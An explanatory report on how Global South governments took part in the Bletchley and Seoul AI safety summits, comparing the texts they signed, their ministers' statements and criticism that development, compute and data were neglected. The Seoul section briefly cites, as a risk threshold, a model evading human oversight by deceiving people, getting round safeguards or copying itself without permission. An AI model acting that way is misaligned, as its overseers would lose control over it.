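# Global South governments at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits: their part and the grievances

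## Who attended the two summits and who signed what

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, were the first two in a series of international meetings on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second, and France held a third in early 2025. Governments, AI companies and researchers took part at both Bletchley and Seoul. Five documents are relevant here, four from the governments and one from the companies.

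A dispute has since arisen over the place of the Global South at these meetings, loosely the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. It centres on seven governments: Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. All seven agreed the main text of the Bletchley summit, but none is among the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration, the best-known text of the second summit. A comparison of the lists of names shows that it is mostly wrong to conclude from this that the organisers dropped the Global South in the six months between the summits.

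Both summits dealt mainly with "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The governments worried about people deliberately misusing such models and about operators losing control of them. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

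No text from either summit is legally binding. Governments "resolve", "affirm", "plan" and "intend" in them, and they gave no body the power to check progress or punish a breach. Several participants at Bletchley thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), but they left the matter to later meetings. Officials and journalists usually call the countries listed at the end of the Bletchley Declaration signatories, which is a loose term because the text calls them "the countries represented".

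### Leaders in one session, ministers in another

About 150 people attended the Bletchley summit, and they followed a common programme on the first day. The UK government's programme page, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists opening remarks from the host and from "nations at the frontier of AI development", followed by eight round tables. Four covered risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and the effects of frontier AI on society, with global inequality listed under the last. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

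On the second day, Sunak convened "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, met her other international counterparts separately to agree next steps. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that Sunak's group would include the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The group was to hold one session on international priorities for the next five years and another, with the companies, on state-backed testing of models before release.

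Seoul had the same two levels, and the leaders met first. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) had announced a "mini virtual summit", and the leaders' session fit that description. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired it online on 21 May, with what the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), called "a limited number of participants". It lasted an hour and 42 minutes, going by the times in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, and the Japanese prime minister took part by video message. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada listed the attendees as the G7, Singapore, the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and AI developers such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

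The ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the organisers had reused the Bletchley invitation list and had again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. So the inner group left out China, which has some of the world's leading AI companies, and rich countries such as Switzerland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the Global South.

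### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries, including the seven, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks and extend it to more countries. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, which could differ with national circumstances and law. The domestic work includes more transparency from developers, metrics and tools for testing, and public-sector research capacity. The governments also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies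 that develop the most powerful systems.

That amounts to a promise to study the problem together and meet again. The text does not require any government to test a model or any company to hand one over.

All the countries present backed one concrete project, a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, with an advisory panel drawn from the participating countries. The report, which later became the International AI Safety Report, gave the seven a standing link to the process whichever sessions their ministers attended.

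Their presence also helped the hosts. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers described the signatories as representing a majority of the world's population and economy. The population claim depends on the seven. India alone has more than a sixth of the world's people, and the signatories outside the seven have well under half.

The safety testing statement came out of Sunak's small group on 2 November. Formally, it is the British chair's statement of what a session concluded. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, plus the EU. It also lists the developers Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

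This document is more practical than the previous day's declaration. The participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, including for national security risks. Governments planned to invest in their capacity to test models, lend each other staff, and work towards shared methods and eventually shared standards. They recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries, in collaboration with governments that have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". As its contribution, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models and researching their risks.

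The statement describes countries outside the group mainly as beneficiaries. The governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely, and to help developing-country partners build their own testing skills "as appropriate". They also preserved any government's right to protect its citizens from a model used on its territory.

British accounts differed on who had agreed to the testing plan. The chair's summary accurately attributes it to "a number of countries" and the companies. The statement to Parliament a week later lists it first among measures agreed by "an unprecedented range of attendees", which a reader could easily take to mean all 28 countries.

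### What governments agreed at Seoul

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three government texts from the second summit: the Seoul Declaration, its annex and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The leaders' session produced the first two. The declaration lists the same ten countries and the EU as the safety testing statement, which the leaders acknowledged in the annex as a product of the "Bletchley Leaders' Session". So the group of signatories had already narrowed in November 2023, one day after the Bletchley Declaration, and not in May 2024, as critics say. The change drew less notice in 2023 because the Bletchley Declaration, with its wider group of signatories, came first and took the headlines.

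In the declaration, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals. They supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, and said they would "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governance. The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, deals with the science of safety. It mentions steps such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, jointly building evaluations and data sets, and forming an international network "among key partners".

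On 22 May, 27 countries, including six of the seven, and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. It is the longest of the government texts and the most specific on risk thresholds. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe unless mitigated, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They wanted proposals ready before the French summit. They also planned to share evaluation data sets and work together on guidelines for safety testing, and they saw a need for testing methods that take account of the world's cultures and languages.

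At Seoul, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda agreed to the document that contains the plan to develop shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds. The leaders' declaration of the previous day has no equivalent plan. This counts against the view that Seoul shut the Global South out of serious safety work.

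The plan was an "ambition" to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society, and the statement assigns no specific task to any government. The ministers also limited their role in promoting outside evaluations to models "developed in our jurisdictions", which covers many models for the US or the UK but, at present, almost none for Rwanda.

### What the companies promised, and where they are based

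On the opening day in Seoul, sixteen AI developers agreed to the fifth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* presents the agreement as a world first. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it measures the risks of its models, at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and how it would stay below that point. If no safeguard would suffice, the company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

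Nine of the sixteen are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with its London laboratory, DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. South Korea has two, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and the United Arab Emirates also has two, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI French and Zhipu.ai Chinese. *AI Seoul Summit*, in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine, called the earlier Bletchley list Western-centric, and the Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies made the Seoul list broader. None of the sixteen comes from the seven countries, or from anywhere in Africa or Latin America. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

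The companies were to take advice from trusted actors, "including home governments as appropriate", when setting their thresholds. They made no comparable offer to governments of countries where none of them was based.

Bengio welcomed the commitments but called them voluntary and said that regulation would have to accompany them. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access.

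### Where the seven governments appear

The table shows the four government texts alongside the Seoul participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which covers the whole summit.

| Government | Bletchley Declaration | Safety testing statement | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement | UK list of Seoul participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No |
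| India | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven, only Brazil backed the Bletchley Declaration but did not agree to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The wider list of countries also lost China and Ireland, and gained Mexico and New Zealand. Chinese officials, unlike Brazil's, came to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussions on safety, but China did not agree to the statement. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.

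The last column is harder to interpret, because Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria agreed the Ministerial Statement but are not on the list of participants. A clerical error seems less likely because a second government recorded the same thing. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists nineteen governments as the main participants in the ministers' session and, separately, lower on the same page, a longer list of those that adopted the statement. The three are only on the longer list. A Yonhap report carried by the Philippine News Agency, *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024), also gives the number of countries represented as nineteen. The organisers had expected more, and had promised representatives of 30 countries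 in their programme.

Nine of the 27 countries that agreed to the statement are missing from the Japanese list of those at the ministers' session: Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, Israel, Italy, Mexico, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Wealthier countries were therefore absent too, and absence did not stop a government from agreeing to the statement. The attendee list for Bletchley was also imperfect, since Chile agreed to the declaration there but is not among the governments in the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

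It is uncertain whether Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria followed the Seoul session by video. Neither the British nor the Japanese list mentions remote delegations, and CSIS described the ministers' meeting as in-person. Before the summit, Indonesia's deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, told the South Korean ambassador in Jakarta that he and his minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, would both be in Seoul, as Rizal reported in *Indonesia dan Korsel Kompak Sukseskan Ajang AI Global Forum 2024*. The three governments may have joined online, sent officials too junior for the lists, or only given their agreement from their capitals.

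## What the Global South signatories said and sought

At Bletchley, the seven governments were much less critical of the summit than some outside commentators. Their ministers mostly welcomed the meeting, and several used it to ask for skills, investment and a say in future rules. Their priorities often differed from those of the British hosts, who had called the meeting over the dangers of frontier models. Open criticism of how few countries and companies control AI came later and at other gatherings, most clearly from Brazil.

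Some signatories' positions are better documented than others. The press reported the Indian minister's plenary speech at length, but the main Kenyan text is two sentences in a British press release.

### India

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's minister of state for electronics and IT, addressed the plenary session on 1 November. He described India's approach as "a prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability", according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). Citing social media, he said governments had let innovation run ahead of regulation for 10 to 15 years and had ended up with toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation" online. He wanted rules that hold platforms accountable for harm to their users, whether from AI or the wider internet.

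The hosts were more worried about what the next generation of models might do. Chandrasekhar did not dismiss this concern, and he was due to join the first-day round table on misuse, which covered biosecurity and cybersecurity. But he was also enthusiastic about AI, calling it "the next big opportunity". He said he did not understand the phrase "AI for good", since nobody should doubt that technology must serve good ends.

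Chandrasekhar came closest to the later grievances when he cited Prime Minister Narendra Modi's view that a coalition of nations should drive the future of technology, rather than one or two countries. He named no country, and the remark is hard to read as a complaint about Bletchley, where 28 countries were present. It better fits the smaller group that Sunak convened the next day, but Chandrasekhar spoke before that group met.

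IndiaAI (2023), the Indian government's AI portal, reported that Chandrasekhar attended two ministers' round tables on the second day. One dealt with frontier risks and future collaboration. At the other, on the opportunities of AI, he promoted its use in public services. At the time, India chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, and Chandrasekhar invited every country to its meeting in December. He also met his British, Australian, Dutch and Irish counterparts, and told the Australian minister that the world increasingly recognised the technological potential of India and the Global South. India wanted a leading role for itself, and it hosted the series' fourth summit in 2026.

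Some of these themes appear in the chairs' summaries of the second day, which the UK government published as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Ministers agreed that the work should be inclusive and draw on the Global Partnership on AI, and some worried about deepfakes in coming elections, a subject that ThePrint had expected Chandrasekhar to raise. The summaries do not attribute any point to a particular minister, so India's influence on them can only be inferred.

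### Nigeria, Rwanda and Kenya

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister for the digital economy, told the summit that AI offered a chance to create "ubiquitous access to insights and intelligence for global development". He added that AI had to be developed safely, ethically and inclusively, as Quenum (2023) reported in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*. Nigeria had no national AI strategy at the time, though Tijani had announced plans for one. In October, Nigeria had launched a grant scheme for 45 start-ups and researchers, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*.

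The most concrete thing on offer to African governments at Bletchley was money. On the opening day the UK announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, and put in £38 million itself. UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023) lists the aims of the British part:

- at least eight responsible-AI research labs, new or expanded, at African universities
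- sound regulatory frameworks in at least ten countries
- access to the benefits of AI for the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- five or more African countries with real influence in the worldwide debate on AI

The partners also promised to invest in models built with African data, skills and computing power. Nigeria would get postgraduate research training and local data sets, and Kenya would get support for innovation.

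Ministers from all three African signatories commented in that press release. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, was the bluntest, saying that Africa had lagged behind in earlier technological revolutions because it lacked the capacity to produce and add value locally. She said the programme would help Africans become "producers, not just consumers", and promoted Rwanda as a "proof of concept hub" for the continent. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy that April and earmarked about $76.5 million for it over five years.

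Tijani wrote of a duty to ensure Nigeria could take part in creating value from AI and of working with "long-standing allies" to deepen its capacity. Eliud Owalo, then Kenya's cabinet secretary for information and the digital economy, expected the partnership to open opportunities, broaden preparedness for risks and "ensure that developing countries are not left behind".

Owalo's comment does not show who attended for Kenya or what the Kenyan delegation said in the sessions. Condia photographed Tijani and Ingabire at the summit, but the only comment it published on Kenya's position came from a Harvard researcher.

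These comments suggest that the three governments mostly wanted the capacity to build and use AI at home. Their friendly tone proves little, because a donor's press release about a new grant is an unlikely place for criticism. The funding was not obviously a reward for signing. Neither the declaration nor the press release made one depend on the other, and the programme aims to help ten countries write regulation, when only three African governments were at the summit. The programme has outlasted the government that launched it. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* lists Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Gates Foundation, Germany, Japan and Sweden among its later partners.

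At a later panel discussion, a moderator said the summit process had begun at Bletchley with the hope of a global compact on AI, and asked whether one was possible. Ingabire thought it was, but said it would have to reflect different cultural and linguistic contexts, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

### Indonesia and the Philippines

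Indonesia sent Nezar Patria, its deputy communications minister. Hammam Riza, who heads an Indonesian body for AI research and industrial innovation, was also a delegate, according to Brookings (2025). The Indonesian news agency ANTARA (2023) reported that Patria listed dangers including faulty algorithms, human bias, deepfakes, phishing, copyright disputes, job losses and threats to data privacy. Nearly all of these concern systems that people already use.

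Patria asked those who develop and use AI to plan for its effects over the short, medium and long term. He asked users to have good intentions and avoid harmful uses. He also wanted a global and inclusive platform for regular discussion of how AI is developing and how people use it. It is unclear from ANTARA's report whether he wanted the summits to grow into this platform or a new one to be created. He ended by thanking the UK for organising the first international forum specifically on AI safety.

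In October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the British embassy held a round table with Philippine officials, academics and business leaders. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, then an undersecretary at the Department of Information and Communications Technology, said the department was "thankful for the inclusion of the Philippines in this ministerial level discussion". It wanted to learn, share research and help develop clear standards and metrics. The UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador* also lists training, data literacy and wider consultation among the Philippines' objectives for the summit.

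The department's secretary, Ivan John Uy, represented the country at both summits. In Seoul he called for governments to "prioritize safety, foster innovation, and ensure inclusivity", the three themes of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in the same order. *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (Batapa-Sigue, 2024) reprinted the statement with a summary that gives innovation and inclusivity as much space as safety.

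Those parts of the statement come closer to what the seven had asked for at Bletchley than the passages on risk thresholds do. The ministers agreed that people should share the benefits of AI equitably. They committed to AI education and to making AI resources easier to get for small firms, universities and individuals, and they saw a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries. They attached no budget or deadline to any of this. They also encouraged developing countries to take part in joint efforts towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but the passage on safety testing contains no similar invitation.

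Philippine officials treated attendance as a benefit in itself. *Philippines Advocates for Safe and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Philippine Embassy in Seoul in March, described the country as one of 27 that "sit on the board of AI Safety". Bletchley created no board of that name, and the embassy may have meant the expert panel or the group of countries invited. In *AI Governance with Purpose*, written after she left office, Batapa-Sigue (2025) said her team had "ensured that the Philippines had a seat at the table". She was describing her own record and could be expected to present it favourably, but she clearly did not regard the summits as closed to countries like hers.

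### Brazil

Brazil's position is the hardest of the seven to determine. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Brazil among the governments at Bletchley but names no delegates. It is unclear who spoke for Brazil there or what they said.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names the governments that agreed to it but does not explain why others are missing.

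About three weeks after the Seoul summit, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil addressed the G7 leaders in June 2024. He called for AI that "also has the face of the Global South" and for intergovernmental governance in which every state has a seat, as Verdélio (2024) reported for the state agency Agência Brasil. Neither Bletchley nor Seoul would meet that standard, since the hosts chose whom to invite.

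Brazil's conduct does not fit a boycott. It had taken part in Bletchley on the same terms, and its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, spoke at the next summit in the series, in Paris in February 2025. He warned that an AI revolution left "in the hands of a few actors" could have serious consequences for democracy. He wanted the UN involved and developing countries adequately represented, according to O Mundo Diplomático.

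### The seat on the expert panel

Governments that took part at Bletchley gained one continuing role, a place on the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. On the second day, ministers urged governments to nominate panel members, and all seven did. The report's first full edition, from January 2025, lists a member for each, including Riza for Indonesia and Dominic Ligot, who works in data analytics, for the Philippines. Brazil kept its place although it had not agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

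The panel's members comment on drafts of the report, but Bengio, as chair, and the independent experts who write it have the final say over its content. Rwanda's nominee, for example, could object that a draft neglects African languages but could not make the writers change it. The report summarises scientific evidence and does not recommend particular policies. The panel also has no say in which models the safety institutes test or when a company should hold a model back.

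Still, a Kenyan nominee sits on it alongside those of the large AI powers, which was not the case in the leaders' sessions. Governments have also found the report useful at home. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition, with the support of more than 30 countries. ANTARA's *Indonesia pushes for public protection in AI development* (2026) cites that edition in its account of Patria's case for protecting the public from disinformation and other harms. By then, the concerns also included the concentration of technological power.

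### Who voiced the grievances

The seven were less visible at Bletchley than some other countries. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), nobody from their governments chaired any of the eight first-day round tables. Ministers from Canada and Singapore chaired one each, British officials chaired two, and a Chinese scientist and three people from American institutions chaired the rest. Participants in one session made narrowing global inequalities a priority for the next 12 months, and those in the scientists' session warned against concentrated power and called for "geographical and linguistic inclusion". Again, the summaries do not record who raised these points.

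In 2023 the explicit complaints about representation came from people outside the Global South governments. At Bletchley, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digital affairs, called for more voices from the Global South, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found it remarkable that the hosts had included Global South governments at all. But they judged the region's representation among the other guests "middling at best" and complained that the agenda tilted towards catastrophic risk.

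The seven governments mostly offered a different set of priorities at Bletchley. India wanted accountable platforms, Indonesia wanted action on deepfakes and job losses, and the African ministers wanted the means to produce AI. Ministers could hold these priorities and still think the summit worthwhile, as Patria evidently did.

Some of the governments spoke more pointedly from mid-2024, although their remarks were about AI governance in general. Besides Lula and Vieira, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, used the Paris summit to call for inclusive and equitable governance. *Indonesia calls for inclusive and equitable AI governance* (Azhar, 2025) described the country as ready to bridge the interests of developing and developed countries. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India and Indonesia, signed a declaration on fair access to AI for countries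 at every level of development. *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, D'Auria's report for the group's Brazilian presidency, quoted Lula as saying then that AI must not be "a privilege for the few".

The lack of complaint in 2023 is weak evidence that the governments were satisfied. Ministers seldom attack a host in public, least of all one that is announcing development money the same day, and much of the discussion was private. Their later conduct is better evidence, since six of the seven agreed to a second text at Seoul and the seventh attended the Paris summit.

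## The charge that development, access and data were neglected

Before the Bletchley summit opened, critics argued that governments were about to spend two days on disasters that might happen, while people were already losing jobs and being denied loans because of AI, and most countries lacked the means to build it. For the Global South, the complaint is that the summits neglected development, access to the technology, and the data that goes into it. The records of the two summits support some parts of this complaint much better than others.

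### Present needs and possible disasters

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories described the summit as "a closed-door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. They were concerned about harms already happening: employers firing people by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police relying on discredited prediction software. They also objected to frontier AI companies trying to shape the rules.

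The letter is only indirect evidence of what the Global South wanted. Its coordinators are British, and so are most of the signatories that Computer Weekly names. But the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, also signed.

Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied the argument to poorer countries in the same week. He complained that the summit would cover only misuse and loss of control, which meant little to countries where AI was already doing social and environmental damage. He had interviewed residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, Chile, who were fighting a planned Google data centre. They expected it to use 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. Lehuedé was wrong about the summit's themes, since the programme also had sessions on leaps in capability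 and on AI's effects on society. But it did leave out data centres and water.

The disagreement is over priority, since nobody at Bletchley denied that poorer countries needed better healthcare, farming, jobs and public services. A country with too few trained sonographers could benefit now from software that helps other staff read ultrasound scans, but it is less obvious what it gains from a meeting about models that might escape human control.

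African governments have tended to put development first in their own texts. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists the strategy's four categories of risk: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values. Loss of control is not a separate category. In April 2025, 49 of the union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on AI in Kigali, which came with a proposed $60 billion fund. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, Brookings Institution, 2025) noted that the declaration emphasised development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk.

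### Compute, connectivity and skills

Before Bletchley, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cited research that ranked no African country in the top 50 for AI preparedness. Of the 25 lowest-scoring countries, 21 were African, according to ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI's Social Harms*.

Poor connectivity is part of the reason. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, showing that 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries and 67% worldwide. Skilled people also leave for higher salaries and better equipment in the main technology hubs.

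The gap in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, is even wider. A few countries, mostly in the Global North, host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centres, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The United States alone has almost half the world's data centres of all kinds. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, more than almost any university or start-up in any country can afford.

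Recent projects in Africa give a sense of the scale. In August 2026, four companies began installing just over 400 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, in South Africa for what they call the continent's most powerful AI cloud, according to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). In February 2026, an Italian-backed scheme offered 130 African innovators 1.5 million hours of GPU time, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Shared equally, that is about 16 months of continuous use of one GPU for each innovator.

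### Training data and the people who label it

Developers train most large models on data that under-represents African, Asian and Latin American languages and ways of life. Countries that import these models get systems that often miss local conditions and that Okolo and Raji describe as designed for other contexts. Tomas van der Heijden, who runs the Berlin software firm Briink, told ESG Investor just after Bletchley that models were "not going to be tailored" to the Global South's needs unless it had influence over their training.

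Some countries with little say over the models also supply labour for them. Lehuedé pointed out in the week of the summit that companies paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label training data, some of it distressing. Two years later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) still listed exploitative data labelling among harms that are poorly documented and seldom a priority in global policy discussions.

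The charge of neglect is strongest on data. Governments discussed bias and language at both summits. But the Bletchley Declaration, the published summaries of the first-day round tables and the three Seoul texts contain nothing about data labellers or their pay, although Kenya agreed to the declaration and to the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

### How Bletchley divided its time

The eight round tables on the first day are the best evidence of what the agenda covered. The table is based on the UK government's summaries of them, which it discussed with the chairs before publishing.

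| Round table | Chair | Based in | Closest point to development, access or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, innovation minister | Canada | None |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | Hopes for health and education |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, communications minister | Singapore | None |
| 4. Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | United States | Threats to equality, including in healthcare and development |
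| 5. What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, technology secretary | United Kingdom | None |
| 6. What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | United States | Education and skills to close the digital divide |
| 7. What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | United States | Sharing benefits so as to narrow global inequalities |
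| 8. What scientists should do | Angela McLean, chief scientific adviser | United Kingdom | Geographical and linguistic inclusion |

No session was about development, compute or training data. The brief for the fourth round table listed global inequalities as the last of three examples, after crime and online safety, and election disruption. Similarly, four of the summit's five official objectives dealt with understanding and reducing the risks of frontier AI, and the fifth with showing how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

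Participants discussed a wider range of issues than the agenda covered. Those in Schaake's session called the societal risks of existing frontier AI "an existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality, a phrase others used only for AI escaping human control. In Cuéllar's session, narrowing inequalities was one of only three priorities.

The chair's summary of the whole summit is closer to the critics' position. Participants told the UK government that developing countries may lack the technology to design AI but will still feel the effects of its use. They discussed the unequal harm caused by training on biased data, and some ranked access to data and compute among the most critical conditions for AI safety. That was a good reason to put access on the safety agenda, but equity came last of the eight topics that participants left for later summits, after open-source models and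 election interference. It was also the vaguest topic, described as a general need for as many people as possible to benefit from AI and be safe from its harms.

### Promises on development and on safety

The organisers could reasonably argue in their defence that they had called a meeting on frontier safety, and that governments could take up development elsewhere, for example at the G20 or through the UN's AI for Good programme. According to the chair's summary, Sunak held that work on the frontier should go ahead alongside action on immediate harms. This defence is weaker for Seoul, where the leaders made inclusivity a goal as well as safety and innovation.

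The table compares what governments agreed on the two subjects.

| Text | Subject | Typical verbs | Money | Target date | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Development | "welcome" | None | None | Nobody named |
| Bletchley Declaration | Safety | "resolve" | None | None | A research network |
| Seoul Declaration and annex | Development | "call for" | None | None | Nobody named |
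| Seoul Declaration and annex | Safety | "support", "intend" | None | None | AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Development | "committed", "recognize the need" | None | None | Nobody named |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Safety | "plan", "recognize" | None | French summit, for risk thresholds | AI safety institutes |

In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks but only welcomed policies that could help to address the development gap. They listed two items as the focus of their joint agenda, both concerning risk.

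In Seoul the leaders called for cooperation to bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries". The ministers were more specific the next day. In the text published by the Australian Government, their joint research with developing countries aims to help those countries design and develop AI as well as use it. This is close to what Rwanda's minister had asked for at Bletchley. The ministers also encouraged developers to consider their energy and resource use, which partly answers Lehuedé's complaint about data centres. But they promised easier access only to unspecified "AI-related resources" and did not name compute.

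The Seoul ministers' plans on safety were worth more than their commitments on development, although the commitments were worded more firmly. The ministers were "committed" to AI education and easier access, but only planned to work together on testing and risk thresholds. Safety institutes were there to carry out those plans, and the work on thresholds had a target date. Nobody was responsible for keeping the commitments on education and access.

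None of the texts commits money to safety or development. National governments funded both, and Britain's gave more to safety. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said in a speech that the government had already invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI safety, Computer Weekly reported. At Bletchley, the government pledged £38 million to AI for Development, its collaboration with other donors in Africa.

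### What the AI for Development money has delivered

The collaboration was the organisers' most substantial answer to the critics. Africanews reported that the UK made its pledge after facing criticism for looking only at risks. The open letter can hardly have prompted it, because two days is too short to line up the other donors. The programme, known as AI4D, was not entirely new. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Sweden's aid agency had started a forerunner in 2020 with 20 million Canadian dollars, and the new partnership consolidated and expanded that and several other projects, according to AI4D's timeline.

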